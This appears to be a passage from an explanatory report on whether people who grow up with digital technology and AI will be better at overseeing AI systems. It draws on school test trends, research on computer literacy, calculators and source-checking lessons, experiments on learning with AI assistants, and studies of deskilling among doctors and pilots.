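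ICILS and PISA instead test new pupils of about the same age each time, so age cannot explain why pupils did worse in 2023 than in 2013. The fall must come from a cohort effect, a period effect or both. If being born later into a more digital world gave pupils a large advantage, their scores should have risen, unless something else lowered them by more.

All the pupils in these tests are digital natives by Prensky's definition, since those tested in 2013 were born in about 1999 and those tested in 2023 in about 2009. The tests therefore cannot compare digital natives with digital immigrants, and a 14-year-old in 2023 may still have been better with a computer than a typical 60-year-old. The results bear on a narrower claim, that each generation will be more skilled than the last because it grows up with more technology. People rely on this claim when they expect the next generation to be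 better at overseeing AI.

### Could falling effort or the pandemic explain the falls?

PISA scores do not affect pupils' grades, so a fall might mean pupils are trying less hard. In most countries, pupils in 2025 reported putting less effort into the test than those in 2018 and 2022 did. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* looked for signs of this in pupils' behaviour. If pupils had been tiring more quickly, reading scores should have fallen most among those who took the reading test in the second hour. More often than not, the fall was larger among those who took it in the first hour.

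The OECD also checked for pupils who gave the same response to every statement in a set where some statements conflict, such as "I feel lonely at school" and "I make friends easily at school". Across 23 OECD countries, this careless pattern was slightly less common in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022, so tiredness and carelessness do not seem to explain much of the fall. But the rise in hasty answers suggests that some pupils who are awake and read the questions still do not try hard at difficult ones. Part of the apparent loss of skill may therefore be a loss of effort. An overseer's job has higher stakes than a school test, and some of these pupils may well try harder at it.

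The pandemic is the most obvious period effect. It came between the 2018 and 2023 rounds of ICILS, and the pupils who took PISA in 2025 were about 10 or 11 when it began. But the length of school closures does not predict the changes in scores well. Between February and June 2020, Sweden did not close its schools, while Costa Rica closed them for around 20 weeks. From 2022 to 2025, reading scores fell by about 21 points in Sweden and did not change significantly in Costa Rica. The pandemic could have done harm in other ways, such as through absences that continued after schools reopened.

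Much of the decline also appears to have begun earlier in childhood. Schleicher compared PISA with PIRLS, a reading test for children who are mostly 9 or 10, and found that most of the falls in PISA followed earlier falls among these younger children. Many of the children who took PIRLS in 2016, four years before the pandemic, were old enough for PISA in 2022. Average PISA scores had been declining since 2012 in reading and 2009 in science. Mathematics scores held up until 2018 and then dropped sharply, so the pandemic is a more plausible cause of that drop.

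The pandemic's effect is harder to judge in ICILS, which has had only three rounds, with few countries taking part in all of them. The pandemic may have hidden a real advantage of being born later. If so, that advantage was too small to make up for a few years of disrupted schooling.

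## Why does frequent use not lead to understanding?

Pupils used computers more and more between 2013 and 2023 but did no better on computer tests, even though practice usually makes people better at things. This is probably because people learn what their tasks require, and well-designed software requires very little of its users.

Suppose a student writes her essays on a tablet. She learns to open the app, type and share the result, because she can't hand in an essay otherwise. The app saves her work automatically and lists her recent documents, so she never has to find out where it keeps them. She could still learn this from a mistake, but only if she notices it. If she corrects one copy of an essay and hands in another, she may get a lower mark without knowing why. After a hundred essays she will be quick with the app, but she may still not know where it keeps her work.

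Students at the University of Tennessee seem to have learned in this way. According to *The tech-savvy generation?*, a survey of their experience with computers, they knew web browsers, word processors, email and course software well, and learned other programs when a course required them to.

### Files and folders

A computer keeps each file in a folder, and folders can sit inside other folders, so they branch like a tree. A file's path, such as Documents/Statistics/Week 3/survey.csv, lists the folders that lead to it. Anyone who understands this can find a lost file, tell two copies apart, and point a program to the right one.

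Early home computers forced their owners to learn details of this kind. Someone who switched on a BBC Micro, a popular British computer of the 1980s, saw a prompt and had to type a command even to load a game. In a blog post called *Digital natives*, the software engineer Brandur Leach lists what people later needed to know to own a PC and use the early internet. The table sets his examples beside what a phone user needs now:

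| Task | Early PC owner | Phone user |
|---|---|---|
| Get a working computer | How to build one from parts | How to switch it on |
| Get online | How to follow a modem's technical documentation and fix faults | The Wi-Fi password |
| Play a game with friends | Basic networking | Which button to tap |
| Publish a personal page | Basic HTML, the code behind web pages, and how to set up a web server | How to open an account |

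A phone user who wants an old photo opens the photo app or searches for "beach", and need never see a folder.

Leach concedes that few people of any generation could explain the technology in depth, and that most people moved to easier services as soon as these appeared. Early users were also unusual, since people who couldn't cope with a modem stayed offline. So his examples show that a minority had to understand computers to take part, not that the average person used to understand them better.

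University teachers have noticed that many students now lack the folder model. In *human capital and filepaths* (2021), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, a lecturer recalls that some undergraduates in an advanced data analytics class in 2017 did not know how to locate files on a PC. They couldn't get far, because an analyst has to tell the software which folder holds the data. According to *The Role of Generative AI in Software Student CollaborAItion* (2025), many students in introductory programming courses have the same trouble because smartphones hide the file structure, students rely on search, and nobody explicitly teaches them how files are organized. The librarians Cole, Mross and Pritt report in *The Myth of the 'Born Digital'* (2024) that some students struggle with file management even in graduate seminars.

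Teachers remember the students who ask for help, so their reports can't show how common the problem is. Eichelberger and Imler (2015), in *How do I send an Email?*, recorded the screens of 39 first-year students at three American campuses working through a list of tasks. Of these students, 92% could open a document, type a few sentences and save it, but 44% could not attach the file to an email and send it. One student, who had just saved a file to the desktop, wrote in the email, "I am sorry I can't find what I did with that download." Some of the others had a simpler problem, such as not recognising the paperclip icon.

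The older students did no better. At one campus, the researchers recruited 15 students over 24. Eleven of them could do neither spreadsheet task, compared with 11 of the 24 students at the other campuses, nearly all of whom were younger. Some of the older students didn't realise that the desktop was still there under their open windows. The study was small and relied on volunteers, but it doesn't support the idea that people understood computers better before smartphones.

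It also recorded a mistake that students can make without learning from it. When the researchers asked for a formula to add up a column of numbers, several students did the sum themselves and typed in the total. The total looks the same as a formula's result, but it will not change if someone later corrects one of the numbers. Beginner programmers make a similar mistake. *A Systematic Review of Common Beginner Programming Mistakes in Data Engineering* (2025) found that they often write a data file's full location on their own computer into a program. The program works on that computer and fails on others, so a student who never shares it has no reason to think anything is wrong.

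Research on students who grew up before smartphones suggests that phones are not the whole problem and that more time with folders would not solve it. In *File references, trees, and computational thinking*, Miller, Perkovic and Settle (2010) studied the mistakes that students at DePaul University in Chicago made when they wrote links between web pages, which requires working out a path from one file to another. Their preliminary results suggested that students do not necessarily learn how the folder tree works just by handling folders and writing links.

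Miller and Settle (2011), in *When Practice Doesn't Make Perfect*, then compared ways of teaching the same skill. Students who did targeted exercises with the help of worked examples learned less than students who only studied examples. Answering questions about the concepts worked about as well as studying examples, but only in some circumstances. One plausible reason the exercises taught less is that students trying to get a link to work pay attention to the link rather than the rule behind it. Most everyday use of AI is practice of this kind, since people are trying to get an answer rather than learn how the system produces it.

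### The Raspberry Pi and the return of programming to schools

In 2006 Eben Upton, then a director of studies at the University of Cambridge, noticed that applicants for computer science were worse at programming than they used to be. He told Times Higher Education, in *With Raspberry Pi, UK can have chips with everything*, that 18-year-olds had less skill than in the 1980s and 1990s. The number of applicants had also fallen sharply. Ingenia's *Chips that changed the classroom* reports a growing view at the time that schools had caused the decline in skill, because they taught pupils to use word processors and spreadsheets but not to write software. Upton had grown up with a BBC Micro, as the University of Cambridge's *The life of Pi* recounts, and wanted to give children something similar. This led to the Raspberry Pi, a programmable computer the size of a credit card that cost about £20.

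Applications to study computer science at Cambridge rose from 200 in 2008 to more than 1,400 in 2020, according to The Index Project's *Impact Stories*, which credits the Raspberry Pi with achieving its original aim. But the technology industry also grew a lot in those years, and probably attracted many of these applicants by itself. The rise in applications doesn't show that students became better programmers, either.

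The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found in *Shut down or restart?* (2012) that many pupils learned nothing in ICT lessons beyond basic skills such as how to use a word processor or a database. One reason was a shortage of qualified teachers. According to the report, only 35% of ICT teachers were specialists, compared with 74% in mathematics.

England replaced ICT in 2014 with a new subject, computing, which covers information technology, digital literacy and computer science. The change put programming back into the curriculum, but schools could not find enough people to teach it. In 2017, the Royal Society found that more than half of England's schools did not offer computer science at GCSE, the exam that pupils take at 16.

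Japan has better evidence of what teaching can achieve. It made "Information I" a compulsory high school subject from 2022 and added it to the national university admissions test in 2025. *Information Skills of University Freshmen and General Informatics Education* (Inagaki, Chubachi and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of a test that Hiroshima University gives its first-year students, about 2,200 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025. The share of correct answers to questions about how computing systems work rose from 42% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Overall results had barely changed the year before.

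Most of these students were born about a year apart and grew up with the same devices, so the new subject and its exam are a much more likely cause than exposure to technology. These results come from only one university, though. The share of students who answered "I don't know" to these questions also fell from 31% to 13%, while the share of wrong answers rose slightly, from 27% to 30%. Some students who would once have said they didn't know may now be giving wrong answers.

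### What calculators did to arithmetic

Research on calculators in schools suggests that hiding the steps of a task does not always erode people's skills. In 1986, Hembree and Dessart combined the results of 79 studies. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons improved their basic skills in every grade except the fourth, when American children are 9 or 10. In that grade, sustained use seemed to hold those skills back.

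Ellington combined 53 studies in her dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), and published an analysis of 54 studies in 2003. She found that pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When pupils took the tests without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculators had done no harm.

These findings come with conditions. In an earlier review, in 1979, Marilyn Suydam concluded that calculators did not harm pupils' calculation on paper as long as they had learned the basics first. Her conclusion did not cover mental arithmetic. In *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) reviewed the evidence on children aged 9 to 14 for the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity. In *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, the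 charity advised that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that older pupils have them more often so that they learn to decide when to use one.

The charity also suggested that teachers show pupils how to estimate an answer before using the calculator. This is evaluative skill on a small scale. A pupil who wants 412 × 19 can estimate that the answer is about 400 × 20, or 8,000. If she types an extra zero and the calculator shows 78,280, she will know the answer is wrong, even if she has forgotten how to do long multiplication.

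So a tool can hide the steps without making pupils less competent, as long as teachers make sure they learn the basics and know how to check the result. But calculators are easier to supervise than AI systems because they almost never get the arithmetic wrong, so pupils only have to catch their own slips. Users of an AI system also have to catch the system's errors, and they often have no quick estimate to compare the answer with. Studies of students who learn with AI assistants are therefore a better guide to AI than calculators are.

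### Short lessons in checking sources

People do not seem to learn how to judge what they find on the web just by using it for years, but a few hours of teaching can help. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how professional fact-checkers, academics and college students evaluated unfamiliar websites. The academics and students often reached the wrong conclusion because they relied on features such as a site's appearance. The fact-checkers left the site almost at once and looked for information about it in other sources, a method called lateral reading.

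*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested whether high school students could learn this. Teachers in an urban school district gave six one-hour lessons over three months as part of a required government course. The researchers compared these classes with matched classes that did not have the lessons, about 500 students in all. The students who had the lessons became better at judging whether online content was credible, and the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance. This result does not show that they became as good as fact-checkers.

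Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) put similar lessons into an online nutrition course that students at a large American state university took in their own time. After the lessons, students evaluated websites better and used lateral reading more often. This is weaker evidence than the school trial, because it compares students' results before and after the course, and they may have improved partly through practice at the test. Both studies also tested students around the time of the teaching, so they can't show whether students still check sources a year later, when no teacher is asking them to.

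Even so, the trials are encouraging for oversight, because they suggest that ordinary teachers can teach people to evaluate claims better in about six hours. The method applies to AI when a chatbot makes a claim that someone else has already investigated, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together. It's less useful when an AI system produces something new, such as a thousand lines of code. No other source will have examined the code, so someone has to understand it directly.

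### When people can safely forget how things work

Expecting everyone to understand every layer of the technology they use would be unreasonable. Programmers gained a lot by giving up assembly language, and learning how a modem works takes time away from other things. People can safely forget a lower layer if it rarely fails, they will notice when it does, and someone else can repair it. These conditions hold for most phone owners, who lose little by never thinking about folders.

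Frequent use is often not enough for an overseer, because her job is to notice and diagnose failures that others would miss. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to summarise this year's sales, and the folder also contains last year's figures under a similar name. The agent opens the wrong file and writes a clear summary of it. The manager is unlikely to ask which file the agent used if she has never had to think about files and does not know that there may be two versions.

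How deeply an overseer needs to understand a system depends on which faults she is responsible for. The hiring manager with the video interviews needs to know that the system scores a transcript rather than the recording, but not how software turns speech into text. The technician who maintains the system needs to know much more. Neither is likely to learn what they need to know from everyday use, because the transcript is usually good enough that nobody has a reason to look at it.

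Leaving the lower layers to specialists also works only if enough people still become specialists. Many of Britain's young programmers had learned on home computers, though nobody had planned it. When computers became easier to use, fewer people learned this way, and Cambridge noticed only after its applicants had changed.

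## Does using AI build or weaken the skills needed to check it?

Using AI can affect a person's skills in three ways. A trainee programmer who lets an AI assistant fix all her errors may never learn to find them herself, which medical educators call "never-skilling". An experienced programmer who does the same may lose his ability to find errors, which is called deskilling. And a programmer who asks the assistant to explain her errors may become better at finding them than she would have without it.

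For people who grow up with AI, the bigger worry is never-skilling, or not learning a skill in the first place. This is harder to notice because a trainee has no earlier performance to compare with, while an experienced programmer may remember being better. In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) describe another danger, "mis-skilling", in which a person mistakes flawed learning for real learning.

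### Programmers with and without an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the experiment most relevant to oversight. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run. A random half had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete and correct solutions to both tasks.

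Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. It covered finding bugs, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library, which Shen and Tamkin considered necessary skills for supervising AI-written code. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group that had used AI averaged 50% and the group that hadn't averaged 67%. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group had finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

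The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. They did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Their explanation is plausible, though, because an assistant that prevents errors also removes the practice that teaches people to recognise them.

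Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| What the participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
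| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who used the AI to understand the code scored far higher than people who used it to get the code done. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the average programmer without AI, so even this careful use seems to have preserved learning rather than improved it.

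The people who kept asking the AI to check their code had the lowest scores and took the longest. Many reviewers will be tempted to work this way when they don't understand the code.

Goedecke's blog post *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions whether the study proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had concluded. The study does not show that AI made people slower. It also covers only about an hour of work with one library, so it can't show whether AI users would catch up over months on the job. Shen and Tamkin suspect that newer tools could do more harm than the chat assistant in their study, because people had to think about what to ask the assistant. An AI agent that writes the code unprompted requires even less thought.

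Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practise an elite skill in a different style than earlier ones, and that the new style is consistent with AI help. The shift did not come from established users taking up AI. The early stages of never-skilling might look like this, but the paper does not claim that its field data prove AI caused the change.

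### A mathematics trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial in schools. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023. They had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

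One group practised with their textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with textbooks alone. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

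A teacher who looked only at the practice grades would have thought both tools were a great success. An employer could make the same mistake by judging junior staff on work they produce with AI. GPT Tutor's results are reassuring but not impressive, because students did more than twice as well in practice but did not have a comparable advantage when they worked alone.

### Fifteen minutes of help

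*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after much briefer use. In three experiments, the researchers asked 1,222 Americans, recruited online, to solve a series of problems, and gave about half the participants, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-5. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

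| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after having AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak participants. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

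These results are not evidence of deskilling in the usual sense, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI users had missed some practice, and they may have been less willing to try once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. Participants also had little reason to try, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. An overseer has more at stake, but she may also have to switch from easy, assisted work to a hard problem without warning.

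Results here also varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions, though they could still have been less motivated.

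### Experiments that found no harm, or a benefit

Some experiments have found no loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several, including one by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 participants who took their tests under supervision. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 61st if scores follow a bell curve. Most of the gain remained a week later.

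Among people who had the assistant, those who used it to explain concepts gained the most, and those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern, but their average effect was in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that the two studies had different proportions of AI users who wanted explanations and who wanted finished work.

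In a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues (2025), those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but learned about as much as the others. They also monitored their own work less, which Fan and colleagues called "metacognitive laziness". In a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, undergraduates who did coursework with AI retained less of the material. AI access therefore does not always harm learning, but people who let AI do the thinking for them do badly in nearly every study that looks at how participants used it.

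### Do experienced doctors lose their skills?

The main evidence that using AI weakens skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Missed adenomas can have serious consequences.

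But this was an observational study, with no comparison group of doctors who never received AI. Detection may already have been falling, or may vary with the season. The patients examined without AI may also have been less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for some differences, but could not adjust for all of them. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. If the fall was real, the doctors may have been searching less carefully rather than losing the ability to recognise an adenoma.

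A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rough substitute for finding an adenoma:

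| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about equally well throughout, which weakens the case for deskilling but does not overturn it. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after using AI than before, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. Budzyń and colleagues estimated a 31% fall, with a margin from 11% to 47%. The ranges overlap, so a modest loss would be consistent with both studies. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

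AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept some of the improvement afterwards, but most of this lasting gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each procedure. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and those three had been among the ones who found the fewest polyps.

Pedersen and colleagues concluded that these doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. But their first-phase and last-phase procedures were on average about 17 months apart, and doctors at this stage might be expected to improve with practice. The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show whether AI held these doctors back. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six doctors,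 reported that those who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

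This is the more worrying kind of loss for oversight, because a supervisor of an automated system may seldom need to take the controls but always needs to know what the system is doing and whether its information is right. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who stayed actively engaged in following the flight while the automation flew kept these mental skills better. The study included few pilots, and none had spent a career without automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost or how much they never had.

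Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that hand-flying skills can also weaken without recent practice. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, without the usual guidance. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

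This study also compared existing groups, and long-haul pilots differ from short-haul pilots in other ways. They make fewer landings a month, so they would get less practice even without autopilot. But the finding suggests that long experience doesn't replace recent practice, which is the reasoning behind rules that require pilots to keep practising. A senior programmer who used to debug code every day may not be able to rely on that experience ten years later.

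### How Go players improved

The strongest evidence that AI can make experts better comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals soon began to study with programs stronger than any human. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals made better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more novel moves, and their novel moves improved.

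An AI program judged the moves in the study, so players who copied AI openings from memory would have scored well without understanding why those openings work. The study also compares play before and after the programs appeared, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed to the improvement. Still, AI is a likely cause, and the improvement showed up in games that professionals play without help.

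Go players also have unusually good conditions for learning from AI. Professionals have trained since childhood, so they can understand why many of the program's moves work. They can replay a lost game, see which move the program rated highest and try out the alternatives. They then play the next game alone and learn from the result how well they did. A hiring manager who follows an AI system's recommendations doesn't get this kind of feedback, because she never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

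Even so, the players are a good example of people becoming more skilled while remaining far less capable than the programs.

### AI tutors

If professionals can learn from programs not designed to teach, tools built for teaching might do more for beginners. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people who worked on mathematics problems. Those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. ChatGPT's hints did at least as well as hints written by human tutors, with no statistically significant difference between them. The experiment tested teaching material written by AI, which is different from giving students a chatbot that will do their homework.

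*AI Cosmos* (2026) found that learners gained about 0.56 standard deviations more from a purpose-built learning system than from an ordinary AI assistant. The system's advantage over an AI model set up to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from getting the AI to teach, which would not require a purpose-built system. The study tested learners immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how much they remembered later.

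Lasting improvement is harder to demonstrate. In the pilot study *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students prepared one case with a chatbot built around their course and another by traditional means. Their written preparation averaged 10.3 out of 12 with the chatbot and 9.4 without it, and they also did better in group discussions after using the chatbot. On a later recall test worth two points, they averaged 1.7 with the chatbot and 1.5 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

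*The effectiveness of GAI-assisted teaching methods in medical education* pooled 50 studies of practical examinations and found a very large average benefit of 1.48 standard deviations. But the results varied so widely between studies that the average is a poor guide to the benefit in any particular course.

The trials give some reason for optimism that AI can teach subjects well. A student who learns more medicine from an AI tutor will be better placed to judge an AI system's diagnosis. But none of these trials tested whether students could catch an AI system's mistakes.

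### AI use in PISA 2025

Schleicher reports that 46% of 15-year-olds surveyed in PISA 2025 said they used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Pupils who did not use AI to summarise texts, research new topics or draft assignments scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did, a gap roughly equal to a year of schooling.

Family background does not explain why pupils who do not use AI score higher. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, they tend to come from poorer families, which usually goes with lower scores. But pupils who find schoolwork difficult may turn to AI more often, in which case low scores would lead to AI use, not result from it. The OECD warns that its results do not show that AI use lowers performance. The pattern also varies by country. In Thailand and Macao, pupils who used AI to draft assignments weekly or daily scored more than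 20 points higher than their classmates.

The purpose and frequency of AI use also matter. Pupils who used AI once or twice a week "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users of similar background, while those who used it almost every day did worse. This fits the experiments but supports them only weakly, because pupils who say they use AI to help them learn may be asking for explanations or for finished answers.

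On the question most relevant to oversight, about six in ten pupils said their lessons had included judging the quality of AI-generated information. Among pupils who used AI daily, those whose lessons regularly included this scored 13 points higher in science than those whose lessons did not, according to Bloomberg's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

The OECD's figures give reason to doubt that teaching pupils to check AI makes it safe for them to use it often. Pupils from better-off families get more of these lessons, and once the OECD accounted for social background, the lessons had no association with science scores across all pupils. Lessons in judging online information in general were positively associated with scores. One explanation the OECD offers is that judging AI output also requires some understanding of how AI systems produce it, which the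 lessons may not have taught.

A science score is an indirect measure of whether such lessons work. The lateral reading trials tested the skill they taught. A trial of AI lessons could do the same by having pupils check chatbot answers with planted errors before and after the course.

### Do people know how good they are with AI?

Most "AI literacy" scales rely on people rating themselves, according to a review by Lintner (2024), so someone who feels qualified to supervise AI after years of daily use could score well without showing that she is. A few scales test knowledge directly, including a multiple-choice test for university students that Hornberger and colleagues published in 2023. A good score on such a test shows that someone knows facts about AI, but not that she can tell when its output is wrong.

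An experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, published in 2026, shows why self-ratings are a poor substitute for measured performance. Participants used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the questions without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

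Such overconfidence also occurs without AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which 157 first-year medical students examined simulated patients, apparently without AI, and at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. But AI can make the problem worse by giving people fluent work that they could not have produced themselves. In another experiment they cite, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and the first group's confidence no longer tracked whether they were right, which is how mis-skilling could begin.

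Tsim and colleagues also describe a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. More than a third of those most familiar with AI reported low confidence. Tsim and colleagues infer from this that exposure alone does not teach people to evaluate AI. The low confidence may be a better sign than they suggest, because misplaced confidence would be more dangerous.

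### Which conditions separate gain from loss?

The clearest condition for keeping a skill while using AI is that people still do the work that exercises it. For an overseer, that work is finding and diagnosing errors. A programmer who lets AI write routine code but tracks down the bugs herself will probably stay good at debugging. If she writes the code and has AI find the bugs, she may produce equally good software but get worse at overseeing AI.

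People also need enough knowledge to learn from what the AI gives them. Go professionals had it before the programs arrived, and pupils who used calculators safely had learned the basics first. Someone who uses AI from her first day in a subject may not know enough to ask a useful follow-up question. So the success of experts who took up AI in mid-career is a poor guide to how well people who train with it from the start will do.

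Regular work without AI keeps a skill in practice and shows people and their employers how much of it they have. The students in Turkey found out only when they lost access to GPT Base. In a workplace where AI is always available, people and their employers may not find out until it fails.

These conditions are unlikely to arise by themselves, because the habits that weaken skills are often the most convenient. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who handed all the coding to AI finished fastest. Most of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment asked for answers, though they could have asked for hints. In one early trial of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, about a quarter of the no-AI group still used it despite stricter warnings. A young programmer with a deadline has even more reason to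 hand the work to AI, and her manager may see only that it arrived on time.

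## Will institutions train and keep skilled overseers?

Falling school scores may be a poor guide to the skill of professional overseers, because employers select and train these people. Suppose a country has 500,000 people in each year group and needs 2,000 new AI overseers a year (both figures are invented). If 7% of each year group reach the top two levels in science, as in PISA 2025, the country has 35,000 strong candidates a year. It could fill every post many times over even if the average score kept falling.

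This is a good objection, and it means we can't argue directly from falling test scores to worse professional oversight. But it assumes that there will be few overseers. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux suggested that perhaps all of us will oversee AI in some form at work. He contrasted a doctor who checks an AI system's advice, and who needed a licence to practise, with someone who uses ChatGPT in a job that requires no licence. Nobody selected the second person for their ability to catch the chatbot's mistakes, so population averages are still relevant to such users.

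Selecting capable people is also only a start. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian while the safety driver, who was there to catch the car's mistakes, was streaming a television show. Laux doesn't excuse this, but he asks why Uber designed such a boring job, and whether anyone checked if drivers had phones with them. How good future overseers are will depend heavily on what institutions do with capable people after hiring them, above all on whether they get enough practice.

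### How automation wears down its supervisors

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automating an industrial plant can erode the skills its operators need. Operators watch the automatic system and take over if something goes wrong, so they need manual skill to control the process and cognitive skill to work out what has failed. An experienced operator can move the process to a new level with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, and the output swings around the target. Once the plant runs itself, operators no longer get the practice that made them experienced.

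Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that something has usually gone wrong by the time a person must intervene, so intervening takes more skill than normal operation. The operator may have little warning and needs time to switch from watching a process to controlling it.

The automated plants of Bainbridge's day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and she also thought that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. If she was right, people who did the work before it was automated are better prepared to supervise the system than people who grow up with it, contrary to the hope that digital natives will be better overseers.

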